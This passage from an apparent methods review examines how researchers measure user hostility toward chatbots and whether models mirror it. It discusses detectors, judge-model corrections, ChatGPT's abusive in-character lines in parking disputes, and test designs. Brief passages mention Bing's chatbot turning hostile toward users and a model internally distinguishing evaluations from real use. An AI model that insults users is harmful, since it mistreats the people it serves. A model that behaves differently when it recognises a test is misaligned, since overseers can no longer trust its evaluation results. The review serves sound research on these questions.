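The adjustment removes false alarms but does not account for missed cases. Estimating recall, the share of all true cases that a detector finds, requires someone to read messages that the detector did not flag. One of the researchers read 29 of these and found four cases of mistreatment, or 13.8%. All four were sexual requests or pressure to play a role, not insults. The 29 messages came from one part of the data and are too few to establish a rate for the whole collection. But if the rate were 13.8% throughout, the detectors would have missed far more mistreatment than they found, and even the bottom of the 95% interval, 5.5%, is several times the 0.90%. The 0.90% is therefore best read as an estimate of what these two detectors can find.

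The precision figures also depend heavily on the judge. It received each message without the surrounding conversation, and in 13% of cases the text that triggered the flag had been cut off. The same researcher relabelled 107 items without seeing the judge's answers. The labels mostly matched, but profanity was the only lexicon category in that check, and nobody checked the judge on jailbreaks or sexual coercion.

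### Why these rates do not describe ordinary use

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from the Vicuna demo and the Chatbot Arena website between April and August 2023. The site was free, needed no registration, and let visitors chat with one model or compare two. The team published leaderboards to keep visitors interested. Many people came to test the models, which can include seeing whether a model will drop its rules. Conversations averaged only two exchanges, which leaves little time for a quarrel to develop. Nearly half used Vicuna-13B, a small open model that is very weak by current standards.

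WildChat, the other large public collection, has its own bias. It offered free access to ChatGPT without an account, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that this may have attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' messages were slightly more toxic around negative feedback in the arena data, but found no significant difference in WildChat. Zeng and colleagues' findings on what comes before a hostile message rest on the arena data alone, so they may not hold in WildChat.

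*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better picture of ordinary use. It analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude on its consumer website over two weeks in April and May 2026. A model labelled 0.9% of the conversations rude to the AI and 81.5% blunt, so a detector that treated bluntness as hostility would flag most of these conversations.

The match with Zeng and colleagues' 0.90% is a coincidence. Shao and colleagues counted whole conversations, and a single rude message can make a conversation count as rude, so their rate per message must be lower. Anthropic had also removed up to 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies, which may have excluded some of the worst abuse. The team checked the labels only lightly. For each label, they compared the model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations, then revised the instructions until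 the two agreed on all ten. Because they used those same conversations to revise the instructions, this agreement is weak evidence that the two would agree on new ones.

### Human coders and judge models

Human coders can use context that a word list ignores. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) had eight gender studies students label 6,837 user messages to three older chatbots. The students saw the bot's last message and the exchange before it, and rated each user message from +1 (not abusive) to −3 (inciting hatred or violence, or attacking the target), with 0 for unclear cases. For abusive messages, they also marked the target and whether the abuse was explicit or implied. At least three students rated every message, and the researchers kept all the ratings instead of reducing them to one per message.

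The students agreed fairly well on whether a message was abusive, scoring 0.69 on a measure similar to kappa, and on its target (0.61). They agreed less on severity (0.46) and least on whether abuse was explicit or implied (0.26). Some read "Are you stupid" as an insult, and others as an indirect remark in the form of a question. So researchers can get fairly dependable labels for whether a message attacks the assistant, but fine distinctions in severity are less reliable.

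The students also tended to rate implied abuse as milder than explicit abuse, whereas people in the small study judged unconventional rudeness more harshly. The two studies used different material, and there is no good basis yet for giving sarcasm a fixed number of points.

In these messages, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the chatbot, whereas most of what the moderation classifier flagged as harassment in the arena data had another target. The work needed to label the target will depend on where the messages come from.

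Judge models can apply similar instructions to far more messages, and they often outperform ready-made classifiers. Zheng and colleagues tested several systems on 110 difficult messages. GPT-4 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, of 0.71, compared with 0.36 for an updated version of OpenAI's moderation tool. The test put the moderation tool at a disadvantage because most of the messages were toxic ones that an earlier version had missed.

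Judges have trouble with implied meaning. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a judge of politeness agreed closely with researchers on 43 clear examples (kappa 0.88). On a separate set of feedback about people's performances, it recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 indirect ones. The people who labelled that set knew what each speaker thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a polite way of saying a recital was bad, but the judge had only the words. A user's sarcasm is hard to score for the same reason, although earlier turns often supply the missing context. For example, a user who writes "Great job" after two failed corrections is probably being sarcastic.

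Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because they can all make the same mistakes. Guey and colleagues had three judge models label assistants' replies to abuse, and in 94% of cases all three agreed on whether the assistant had withdrawn. Measured against human labels, the judges' majority label had an F1 score of 0.84 for hard disengagement but only about 0.65 for soft withdrawal.

If a judge's error rates are known, a formula can correct the rate it reports. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as:

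$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the share of messages the judge flags, $q_1$ is its recall, $q_0$ is the share of harmless messages it leaves unflagged, and $\theta$ is the corrected rate. Suppose a judge flags 3% of all messages, catches 80% of the hostile ones and leaves 98% of the harmless ones unflagged. The corrected rate is $0.01/0.78$, or about 1.3%. If the judge leaves 97.5% of the harmless ones unflagged instead, the corrected rate falls to about 0.6%.

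A change of half a percentage point in $q_0$ thus halves the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 harmless messages estimates $q_0$ only to within about ±0.9 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the main data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small or unrepresentative samples can make the correction itself unreliable. For example, a judge checked on arena messages might make different mistakes on messages to a bank's assistant.

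### A short procedure

1. **Define the target.** Write down what counts as hostility, and settle borderline cases in advance. A jailbreak prompt, for example, counts only if it also insults or threatens the model.

2. **Label who is addressed.** Record separately whether the hostility is aimed at the assistant, at someone else or at nobody in particular. For the assistant's replies, ask whether they attack the user. Show coders the earlier turns, but hide the later ones so that the outcome can't affect the score. Leave any rating of the conversation as a whole for a separate pass.

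3. **Double-code a sample.** Have two people label the same messages independently, and report their agreement for each label. Include messages from both sides of the conversation and some that the detector did not flag. Hostile messages are rare, so a few hundred unflagged ones chosen at random may contain none. It helps to add extra messages from places where hostility is more likely, such as just after a failed answer, and to weight the results so that these don't distort the overall rate.

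4. **Report precision and recall.** Give both figures for users' messages and for the assistant's replies, together with the number of messages behind each. Where several models are under comparison, check the detector on each of them. If it misses sarcasm and one model is more sarcastic than the others, that model will look more polite than it is.

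## Testing whether a model mirrors its user

A model can copy its user's wording without copying the user's temper, so researchers have to test the two separately. They have much better data on wording so far.

### How closely ChatGPT copies wording

Blevins found that people adapt to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other, and also measured how much ChatGPT adapts to people. In both directions, the convergence score is how much more often than usual a reply contains a given kind of word when the message before it did.

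Blevins sampled up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages, all with between 2 and 10 exchanges. These are the English results:

| Feature | ChatGPT following the user | User following ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Function words (average of nine kinds) | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Negation | 0.213 | 0.081 |
| Common nouns (average of 100) | 0.442 | 0.141 |

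ChatGPT followed its users about twice as closely on function words as they followed it, and about three times as closely on nouns. It scored higher than its users in all eight languages. Blevins also cites Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), which found a similar imbalance in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o.

The noun scores partly reflect the topic. The 100 nouns include "code", "file" and "error", and a model can hardly help someone with an error in her code without using those words. But conversations between people have topics too, and their noun scores were only 0.10 to 0.13.

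Some of the imbalance may come from the length of the messages. If $a$ means that the first message has the feature and $b$ means that the reply has it, the score is $P(b \mid a) - P(b)$, which is the same as:

$$\text{Conv} = \frac{P(a, b) - P(a)\,P(b)}{P(a)}$$

The numerator is how much more often the feature appears in both messages than it would by chance. Suppose the feature is a kind of word that appears in 30% of users' messages and 90% of ChatGPT's, with an excess of two percentage points whichever side speaks first. ChatGPT's score is the excess divided by the user's rate, $0.02/0.3$, or 0.067. The user's score is the excess divided by ChatGPT's rate, $0.02/0.9$, or 0.022. ChatGPT seems to follow its user three times as closely as the user follows ChatGPT, although the link is equally strong in both directions. Longer messages contain more kinds of words, and ChatGPT usually writes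 the longer ones, so the formula tends to favour the result Blevins reports. How much of the imbalance this explains depends on how often each side uses each kind of word. Comparisons with human conversation have a similar problem, because the WildChat conversations contained about 20 times as many words as the everyday dialogues between people.

ChatGPT did not consistently copy its users more as conversations went on. Blevins tested for a trend in 32 combinations of language, speaker and type of word. Ten showed a statistically significant trend, some upward and others downward. In English, ChatGPT's score stayed flat for function words and rose slightly for nouns, while in Chinese its score for nouns dropped sharply. The two sides can still grow more alike when the score is flat, because small adjustments in every reply can add up.

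These conversations used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are far behind current models. The study also didn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

### Why a wording score can miss returned insults

A reply can score high on matching a user's function words in almost any tone. If a user writes "You are not listening", the apology "You are right, I did not read the dates properly" and the insult "You are not worth listening to" match her pronouns, verbs and negation equally well. ChatGPT's high score on negation could come partly from placating people, since complaints and admissions of a mistake both often contain "not". Ordinary instructions such as "do not use a table" would also raise the score.

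We could instead apply the formula to hostility itself, by treating "contains an insult" as the feature. This works if only some of the user's messages are hostile. Let $p$ be the share of the user's messages that are hostile, $r_1$ the share of replies to hostile messages that are hostile, and $r_0$ the share of replies to civil messages that are hostile. The overall share of hostile replies is $p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$, and subtracting it from $r_1$ gives:

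$$\text{Conv} = (1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$$

The score is the insult rate in replies to hostile messages minus the rate across all replies, so it can fall as the user becomes more hostile even if the model's behavior doesn't change. A model that replies with an insult to 30% of hostile messages, and never to civil ones, scores 0.27 if a tenth of the user's messages are hostile, 0.15 if half are, and 0.03 if nine in ten are. If every message is hostile, the model scores zero because the two rates are the same.

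The simple difference $r_1 - r_0$ doesn't shrink, staying at 0.30 for the first three users. But we can't calculate it for the fourth, who sends no civil messages from which to estimate $r_0$. We then have to estimate $r_0$ from another conversation that matches the first in everything except the hostility.

### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper scored hostility directly. They went through the five parking arguments one turn at a time. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT the setting and everything the people had said so far, then asked for one named speaker's most plausible reply and an explanation of the choice. At some points, ChatGPT first responded with a request to confirm that the material was for academic work.

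After each ChatGPT reply, the researchers continued the dispute with what the real people had said rather than with ChatGPT's reply. This gave them a human reply and a ChatGPT reply to the same turns, and they scored both using their hand count of insults.

ChatGPT's turns averaged about 1.0 point, and people's turns averaged about 0.5 points more (95% interval for the difference, 0.08 to 0.97). Much of the gap came from people using about three times as many insulting or taboo words per turn. In one dispute, a driver without children had parked in a space for families and asked a passer-by what it had to do with him. The real passer-by answered with a string of obscenities. ChatGPT, given the passer-by's part, replied, "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate".

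That line implies that the driver is inconsiderate without saying so. ChatGPT used this kind of implied impoliteness in 27% of its turns, compared with 9% for the people. When the driver threatened to smash the passer-by's glasses into his face, the passer-by swore at him, while ChatGPT mocked him with "real tough guy, aren't you?" A test of mirroring that counts only open insults would miss most of this and could make a model look much calmer than it is.

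ChatGPT's rudeness also rose as the disputes went on, by about 0.08 points per turn (95% interval 0.01 to 0.14). Over 15 turns that is a rise of about 1.2 points, though it could be as small as 0.15 or as large as 2.1. Some of the later lines were openly abusive. In the dispute over the family space, ChatGPT had the driver call the other man a "speccy little gobshite", and then had that man threaten to damage the car. The paper prints these lines one after the other as a spiral, but ChatGPT wrote each one as a continuation of the real dispute, not as a reply to its own previous line.

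Tantucci and Culpeper also conclude that ChatGPT normally matched the rudeness of the previous turn, because the average mismatch was close to zero, at −0.05 points. But an average can be zero without any matching from turn to turn. Suppose four turns score 0, 1, 2 and 1, and someone answers each with a turn that scores 1. The mismatches are 1, 0, −1 and 0, which average zero, even though the replies were equally rude whatever came before. Better evidence would be the slope, which is how much the reply's score rises for each extra point in the turn it answers. This slope is the $m$ in the earlier formula for quarrels, and it is 0 in this example.

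The 95% interval for ChatGPT's mismatch runs from −0.52 to 0.40, so its replies could be half a point milder than the turns they answer. This is roughly what we would expect from ChatGPT's lower average.

### Predicting a quarrel and taking part in one

ChatGPT was prompted to write what a particular person would plausibly say next. A model that predicted perfectly would write exactly what the people said, obscenities included, whether or not it ever insulted its own users. Similarly, we learn little about how a novelist behaves when someone shouts at her from reading a convincing argument she wrote between characters. The threats show that ChatGPT could write abuse for a character and that its training did not stop it.

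This reading changes what some of the results mean. ChatGPT was sometimes ruder than the real speaker. In one case, a second driver joined an argument by saying "Excuse me" and politely asking the man to move. ChatGPT's line for her began "Jesus, get a grip". The researchers find this especially concerning, but as an answer to the question in the prompt, it is a wrong guess about how polite a stranger would be. ChatGPT's lower average rudeness may be more informative. It could mean that post-training restrained ChatGPT even when it wrote in someone else's voice, or only that ChatGPT underestimated how much people swear in arguments like these.

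The experiment also can't show that a long hostile history weakened ChatGPT's restraint. The real disputes became ruder over time, so in later turns ChatGPT had both a longer history and ruder messages to answer. A model that predicted each line from the latest turn alone could produce the same rise in rudeness. Separating these effects would require comparing disputes with the same final turn but different histories, or adding a civil dispute of the same length for comparison.

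Tantucci and Culpeper also suggest that ChatGPT used sarcasm to avoid escalation. The people in the car parks never heard that sarcasm, so it can't have calmed them. When asked afterwards, ChatGPT did describe one of its sarcastic lines as a way to avoid escalating further, but a plausible explanation of a reply may not describe what produced it.

Lancaster University's announcement, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, says that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The experiment doesn't support this, because nobody had attacked ChatGPT and its lines were milder than people's on average. The paper argues more carefully that training a model both to imitate people and to behave well creates a conflict, which it calls a moral dilemma.

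An OpenAI spokesperson told Desmarais that GPT-4o is gone and that the company has since made its models more reliable in long conversations. Those are fair reasons not to apply the figures to current models. But they don't answer the question, because a newer model might write the same threats when asked for a plausible line in a quarrel and still be courteous to every user who insulted it.

### How current assistants answer insults

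There is less evidence on assistants that reply in their own voice, and most of it suggests they reply calmly or coolly. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen in which the researchers were rude to ChatGPT. ChatGPT engaged less with rude prompts than with polite ones, but was not clearly impolite in return. If that holds more widely, someone who counts only insults will find no mirroring and miss a real change in how the model treats the user.

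*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) has the advantage of testing chatbots with real people, who were often hostile. The chatbots talked with users who had posted toxic comments and encouraged them to reflect. In 21% of the conversations, participants trolled the chatbot or were hostile to it, for example by swearing, dismissing it or trying to jailbreak it. The chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection. This sometimes got the conversation back on course, but in many other cases the participant gave up. The result is encouraging, but "typically" is based on the researchers' reading of the conversations, not a measured rate. A chatbot whose job is to encourage reflection may also be more likely to stay calm than one that is fixing a script.

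In their abuse test, Guey and colleagues gave the eight models no role to play and no system prompt. But their labels for the replies don't cover apology, humour, moral condemnation or returned insults, so a reply that fixed the code and called the user an idiot would count as work on the task. The researchers published all 2,240 replies, so someone could score them for returned insults without running new conversations.

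Zeng and colleagues scored hostility only in users' messages and labelled the assistants' replies for refusals, apologies and hedging. They did not use OpenAI's moderation labels, which the arena data includes for every assistant reply. Comparing those labels after hostile and civil messages would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret because many of the flagged replies would be toxic stories or jokes that users had requested.

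Developers publish some relevant measurements in system cards, which are reports on their tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a slight increase over Claude Sonnet 4.6 in "wet blanket" responses, meaning replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. This measure comes closer to hostility than most published measures of tone. However, the overall rate doesn't show whether the model mirrors its users, because a model that responds this way to everyone could have the same rate as one that does so mainly with rude users.

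Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that negative emotion in the model's text during real use came almost entirely from failed tasks. This emotion may be frustration rather than hostility, but the finding matters for a test of mirroring because users also tend to become angry when a task fails. If a reply sounds irritable after an insult, the failure may have caused both the insult and the irritation.

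In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Claude Opus 4.7 often seemed sycophantic to him, while many people with other attitudes reported that it was hostile. He wonders whether this was because the model knew who he was. Mirroring would produce this pattern, but so would differences in what people asked for or in what they regard as hostile, and an anecdote can't show which explanation is right.

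None of the three studies of abuse (*Taming Toxic Talk*, Guey et al. and Zeng et al.) counts how often an assistant insults a user who has insulted it. Open retaliation looks uncommon in recent models, because the chatbots that talked with real trolls typically stayed calm. Bing's chatbot showed that a released assistant can become hostile in its own voice, but not that it does so in response to insults. It is much less clear whether current models become colder, more sarcastic or less helpful when users abuse them.

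### A test with matched conversations

A direct test would send the same model the same conversation several times and change only the hostility in the user's last message. The spending example could have four versions:

| Last message | What it adds to the complaint |
|---|---|
| "April is still wrong." | Nothing |
| "April is still bloody wrong." | Swearing aimed at nobody |
| "April is still wrong. My bank is run by idiots." | An insult aimed at someone else |
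| "April is still wrong. You're an idiot." | An insult aimed at the assistant |

Every version contains the same information about the fault, so the model has no reason to fix the script better in one than in another. If replies become ruder only after the fourth message, the model is responding to an attack on itself. If they become ruder after all three hostile or sweary messages, it is probably copying any strong language. A model that starts to say "bloody" but stays friendly has adopted the user's style without returning any hostility.

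Guey and colleagues' conversations can't be used for this comparison. Besides the conversations with rising abuse, they ran a smaller set in which the user stayed frustrated without making personal insults. But the two sets also differed in how often the user repeated the same complaint and how much the wording changed, and they warn against treating the difference in results as the effect of abuse.

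The test should also vary whether the model's earlier answers were right. The model may respond differently to an insult after a correct answer than after a wrong one, and if insults only follow wrong answers, a tester can't separate the effect of the insult from the effect of the mistake. After a correct answer, the user can insult the assistant while asking for the next month's total.

**History.** To test whether hostility builds up, the tester can keep the last message fixed and vary the number of hostile messages before it, say none, one, four or nine, in conversations of equal length. This is worth doing twice. In the first run, the tester writes the assistant's earlier replies, all of them polite, so that only the user's hostility differs. In the second, the model writes all its own replies. If the model is ruder by the tenth turn only in the second run, its own earlier rudeness is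 probably carrying over into its later replies, as Gemma's frustration did in the puzzle tests.

The tester should use scripted messages, even though real users would be more realistic. Real users react to the model, so a model that annoys people receives more insults and has more chances to return them. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, 29% of conversations contained hostility in the first round and 11% in the second, when the chatbots took a different approach. Comparing replies between those rounds would mean comparing replies to different amounts of abuse.

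**What to count.** Each reply needs separate scores for open insults aimed at the user, implied impoliteness, and coldness or moralizing. The tester can then report the difference $r_1 - r_0$ for each. With messages at several levels of hostility, it is also possible to estimate the slope:

$$\text{reply's hostility} = c + m \times \text{user's hostility}$$

Here $c$ is how hostile the model is to a civil user. A rude model that treats everyone alike has a high $c$ and an $m$ of zero, while one that returns insults in full has an $m$ near 1. A model that grows gentler as the user gets angrier has a negative $m$, as long as its hostility score can still fall. Ordinary replies already contain no insults, so this change would show up in a warmth score before it showed up in an insult count.

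Returned insults may be rare, so a small sample can easily contain none. If none of $n$ independent replies contains one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. Guey and colleagues have 48 final replies per model. If none of those contained an insult, the limit would be about 6%, which would be a high rate for a customer service assistant. To lower the limit to 1%, a tester needs about 300 replies without an insult. These should come from many different scripts, because 300 replies to one script mostly repeat the same case.

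A judge model, which scores replies for hostility, could find mirroring that isn't there. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Vance, 2026) compared seven language models and a set of classifiers with human raters' labels on 1.25 million news comments and five other collections. The language models tended to rate comments that address someone as "you" as toxic. They therefore flagged too many comments deep in reply threads, where people address each other directly, and this made conversations appear to escalate. The same error could distort a test of assistants. If insults lead to more replies like "You're right to be annoyed, and I'll fix it for you" and fewer that simply post the corrected script, a judge with this bias will record more hostility after insults.

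Suppose a judge flags 6 of 300 replies to insults and none of 300 replies to civil complaints. The measured return rate for insults is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 4%. But all six flags could be false alarms if the judge wrongly flags one in fifty replies that say "you" several times. People should read every flagged reply, which is quick when there are only six, and check a sample of the unflagged ones for sarcasm.

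The judge's scores can also depend on whether it sees the user's message. A judge that sees an insult may read a neutral reply as curt, while one that sees no message will miss sarcasm. The tester can score each reply twice, first with the message the model received and then with the civil version. A person should then read any reply that looks hostile only next to the insult. Before trusting the scores, the tester should also run a model instructed in its system prompt to return insults, and check that the judge catches the hostile replies.

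**Whether the model recognises the test.** According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal activity mostly distinguishes evaluations from real use, though Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Still, a script that moves from a polite request to sustained abuse in five steps doesn't look much like a real user's messages. Building the messages from real complaints, including their typing errors and pasted error messages, would make the test harder to recognise and its results easier to apply to a working product.

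A tester could also give a current model the human turns from the car-park disputes under two prompts. The first would again ask for the most plausible line by a named speaker. The second would tell the model that the angry person is talking to it, and let it answer as itself. If the threats appear only under the first prompt, the model can write hostile dialogue without being hostile to its user. If they appear under both, it mirrors its user, and the developer could then run the same turns through the base model to see whether post-training had reduced the problem or added to it.

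## Finding what the model does that precedes more hostility

Testers can script a user's insults to see how a model answers them, but not a real person's reactions to the model. To study those reactions, researchers have mostly searched past conversations for model replies that tend to come before hostile user messages.

### What follows an apology

Zeng and colleagues paired each assistant reply in the arena conversations with the user message straight after it, which gave 721,020 pairs. They found apologies by searching the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "my bad". Of the 59,300 replies with an apology, 3.16% came just before a message that their lexicon flagged as hostile, compared with 1.66% of the other replies.

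The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Dividing the odds after an apology by the odds after other replies gives the odds ratio, where 1 would mean no difference:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{0.0316/0.9684}{0.0166/0.9834} \approx 1.93$$

The published figure is 1.94, and the small gap comes from rounding. The absolute difference is 1.5 percentage points, or about fifteen extra hostile messages per thousand apologies.

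Most hostile messages don't follow an apology, though. By these rates, the lexicon flagged about 12,900 of the follow-up messages, and only about 1,900 of those came after an apology. Even if apologies caused the entire difference in rates, they would account for roughly 890 flagged messages, or 7% of the total.

Apologies also tend to occur in conversations that differ in other ways, so Zeng and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates an odds ratio while holding other measured features constant. They did the same for refusals:

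| What the estimate takes into account | Apology | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Apologies and refusals together | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| Also hedging, the reply's length, its position and the conversation's length | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| Also whether the lexicon flagged the user's previous message | 1.25 | 1.72 |

The apology figure first drops because many replies count as both an apology and a refusal. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" matches the patterns for both, so some of the hostility that seemed to follow apologies actually followed refusals.

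The last drop occurs because some users were already hostile before the model apologised. A user whose previous message was flagged had about 27 times the odds of sending another flagged message, and a model is likely to apologise to someone who has just insulted it. From the base rate of 1.66%, an odds ratio of 1.25 means roughly four extra hostile messages per thousand apologies instead of fifteen.

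Even 1.25 may be too high, because the lexicon misses some complaints that prompt an apology and often come before hostility. For example, it doesn't flag "April is still wrong", but a model will often apologise for it, and a user who has had to write it twice is more likely to write something worse next. On the other hand, 1.25 describes the effect of one more apology, so it may understate the effect of a habit of apologising. If an early apology provoked an insult, and the model apologised for that too, the regression attributes the next insult mostly to the first insult.

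Zeng and colleagues found the link (an odds ratio above 1) in 20 of the 23 models they could test separately, though only 13 of those results were statistically significant. It wasn't stronger in models that apologised more often. It also held when they left out replies with a refusal (odds ratio 1.62) or conversations with a jailbreak attempt (1.52), but neither estimate accounts for earlier hostility.

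### What the next message contains

These figures include matches in any of the lexicon's eight categories, not only insults and threats. After a refusal, some users probably try again with a jailbreak prompt, so the refusal figures may reflect persistence as well as anger.

The lexicon's category for demands could have produced the apology result by itself, because it includes "stop apologizing" and "don't say sorry", which people hardly ever write unless the model has just apologised. Zeng and colleagues reran the analysis without the three least precise categories, including demands, and the odds ratio rose from 1.56 to 1.69, so those phrases don't explain the link. But the rerun is weak evidence about insults, because across the whole collection about nine in ten flags in the remaining categories are for jailbreaks or sexual coercion.

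They also repeated the analysis with the moderation classifier's harassment and hate labels, which gave 2.19, or 1.64 after accounting for an earlier flagged message. This rules out a quirk of the lexicon, but users who ask for a racist joke, get "I'm sorry" and ask again would produce the same result. Nobody has yet published the odds of hostility after an apology counting only insults and threats. Researchers could easily add this analysis because the conversations and the lexicon are available to them.

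A model can apologise without fixing the problem. A judge model read 60 of the replies with an apology and found 53 genuine apologies. Of those 53 replies, 30 (56.6%) contained only the apology and a refusal or other non-answer. The other 23 also gave a substantive answer, though the judge didn't check whether it was correct. The sample is too small to compare how users reacted to the two kinds of reply, and all 60 replies came from the first 2% of the collection. It also doesn't measure how often a model apologises for a mistake without correcting it, because the 30 include refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't write that".

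### Why apologetic models receive less hostility

The relationship reverses when we compare whole models. Across 24 models, users were less hostile after replies from models that apologised more often, with a correlation of −0.47. Leaving out any one model kept the correlation between −0.56 and −0.43, so no single model was responsible.

An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| Model | Replies with an apology | Hostility after an apology | Hostility after other replies | Hostility overall |
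|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 20% | 2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Weak | 5% | 6% | 3% | 3.15% |

With either model, users are twice as likely to be hostile after an apology. The capable model still receives less hostility overall, because it gives people less to be angry about. A developer who compared only the totals might conclude that apologies calm people down, and so train the weak model to apologise more.

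Zeng and colleagues suggest that the more polished assistants apologise politely, attract calmer users and frustrate them less. Lower frustration fits their results better than calmer users do. If apologetic models attracted calmer users, we would expect those users' first messages to be less hostile, but a model's apology rate had almost no correlation with first-message hostility (0.05).

### Who opens with hostility

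The model can't have provoked the first message of a conversation, because it hasn't replied yet. Zeng and colleagues used the moderation classifier to compare first messages with those that followed a reply. The share of first messages flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, a 36-fold difference. For messages after a reply, the share ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%.

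Copied prompts account for part of the wider range, since removing repeated opening messages cut the 36-fold difference to about 15-fold. That is still more than twice the nearly sevenfold difference after a reply, so most of the variation between models seems to come from who uses them and for what. A developer whose model receives unusual amounts of abuse shouldn't assume that how the model replies is the cause.

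This split has limits. The classifier mostly picks out people who want toxic text, so these figures mainly show that some models attract such people, rather than people who insult the models. In part of the arena, visitors didn't know which model they were talking to, so they couldn't have chosen it for its reputation, but the data don't mark those conversations. Someone a model annoyed last week may also open today's conversation with an insult, which would count as the user's choice even though the model helped cause it.

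### How hostility changes during a session

Different kinds of hostile message occur at different points in a conversation. For jailbreak coercion, demands and false claims of authority combined, the flag rate was 1.14% for first messages, 0.53% for second messages and 0.74% by the twelfth. Many of these users opened with a prepared prompt.

The combined rate of profanity, insults, threats and slurs started at 0.84% and reached 1.25% by the twelfth message. Angry people might have longer conversations, which would raise the later figures without anyone becoming angrier. To check this, Zeng and colleagues looked only at conversations with at least twelve user messages, and the rate still rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth.

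They attribute the rise to growing frustration, which is plausible, but nearly nine in ten flags in this group are for profanity, and most profanity flags are false alarms. A long roleplay that gets cruder would produce the same rise without any hostility towards the assistant. Telling the two apart would require checking samples of flags from the second and twelfth messages, or counting only insults and threats.

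### Eight million messages from 2025 and 2026

The arena conversations date from 2023. The company Searchable has since analyzed messages to current products and found that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026), describes the data as 8 million messages to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026, which users shared voluntarily.

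*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese article on the same analysis, reports that 52% of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. This supports the idea that much of the anger comes from the model failing at the task. But these shares don't show whether an error is more likely than a refusal to provoke an insult, because that also depends on how common each one is. If 20% of replies contained such errors and 2% were refusals or lectures, a refusal or lecture would be about one and a half times as likely as an error to precede a hostile message.

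Searchable also compared complaints that contained swearing with calm corrections. 24 Канал reports that by the end of the conversation, the chatbot had resolved 31% of the complaints with swearing and left 35% unfixed, while it had resolved 41% of the calm ones and left 24% unfixed. About a third of each group falls into neither category. 葉 instead reports that the chatbot resolved 24% of complaints with insults and 35% of those without, but these are probably the unfixed shares with the groups swapped.

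There are several reasons to treat these results cautiously. The company's main measure is a count of derogatory words, which NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) gives as 19.1 in every 10,000 words that Americans typed or said to the chatbots. A count like this includes swearing about other things, such as a broken printer, so the one-in-three figure may overstate abuse aimed at the chatbot. People who share their chats may also differ from those who don't. None of these three news reports explains how Searchable decided that a message was a complaint or that the chatbot had resolved it. This omission matters most for the comparison of fixes.

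Even with perfect labels, the comparison wouldn't show that abuse causes the model to give worse fixes. In the spending example, the user corrects the model calmly at first and insults it only after two failed attempts. A fault that remains after two attempts is more likely to remain at the end of the conversation, whatever she writes next. Her insult also comes later than her calm correction, so fewer turns are left to fix the fault.

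An experiment that held the questions fixed suggested the opposite. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, describes a Penn State study that gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in versions from polite to rude. The rudest versions tended to get the most accurate answers. Short questions to an older model are a poor guide to the fourth turn of a failing coding task, but together with Searchable's figures, the result leaves open whether abuse itself makes a model's work better or worse.

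### How hard tasks could explain the association

Hard tasks alone could produce the whole association. Suppose a fifth of replies come in exchanges that are already going badly:

| State of the exchange | Share of replies | Replies with an apology | Next message hostile, with or without an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going badly | 20% | 25% | 4.5% |
| Going well | 80% | 4% | 1.1% |

In this invented case, apologies have no effect on anyone but are more common in exchanges where people are angry. With the two rows combined, hostility follows 3.17% of apologies and 1.66% of other replies, almost exactly what Zeng and colleagues observed.

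Their controls can't rule this out, because none measures whether the model's answer was right. Leaving out refusals and jailbreaks removes some adversarial conversations but keeps those in which a user's script has failed three times. Zeng and colleagues accept that their analysis can't establish a cause.

The pairing method may also affect the result, because a pair exists only if the user wrote again, and 52% of the replies in the collection were the last in their conversation. Users often leave without replying when their problem is solved or when they have given up. If an apology with a working fix ends more conversations than an apology without one, the apologies that remain in the analysis will be mostly those without a working fix.

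### Whether a chatbot's manner changes how users write

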